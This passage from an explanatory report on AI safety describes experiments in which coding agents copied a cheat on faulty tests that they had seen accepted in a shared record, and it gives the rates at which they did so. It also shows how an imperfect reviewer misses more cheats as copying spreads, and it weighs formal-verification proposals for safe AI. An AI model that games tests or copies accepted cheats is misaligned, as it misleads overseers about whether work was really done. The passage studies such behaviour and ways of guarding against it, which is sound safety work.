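The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating carried over to a new problem in some experiments but not others. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons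 from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real incidents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents, though the strength of the effect is not yet clear.

A sound guard would block every violation, however many agents copied it, but a guard that makes mistakes can miss more violations as more agents copy them. Suppose a reviewer misses one cheat in 172 and a team has 1,000 agents. If 7% of them try to cheat, the reviewer misses 0.4 cheats on average. If 34% try, as agents did after seeing rejected cheats, it misses about two. Each miss can put an accepted cheat in the record for others to copy. A guard's error rate measured on agents working alone may therefore underestimate its failures in a team.

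The guard should also control what enters the shared record. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A designer could go further and enforce "no submission enters the record before it passes the hidden tests", which has the same form as the refund rule. This would also keep agents from seeing rejected cheats, but Vaid leaves open whether removing them would stop cheating from spreading.

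### Could this approach make AI safe in general?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending these ideas to powerful AI systems in the real world. The approach would have three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A shield for a grid world already has all three. The proposal also allows for weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

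In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can give strong guarantees against complex threats. He argues that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself, and he expects that nobody will be able to model these threats accurately enough or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Using probabilities doesn't fully answer this objection, because a calculated probability can also be wrong if the model leaves something out.

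Later evidence from language-model agents is mixed. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce most of the rules for three narrow jobs, so useful specifications can exist. But every benchmark they found with checkable rules for an agent's whole job covered a narrow job. Language models also often get the meaning wrong when they translate prose into a formal planning language. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of these translations had the right meaning on one benchmark. They rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low, so these numbers could change considerably.

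The guards on tool calls don't need a world model because they guarantee much less. The refund guard can guarantee that no refund comes before a successful identity check, but guaranteeing that no thief ever gets a refund would require a model of how thieves obtain other people's details.
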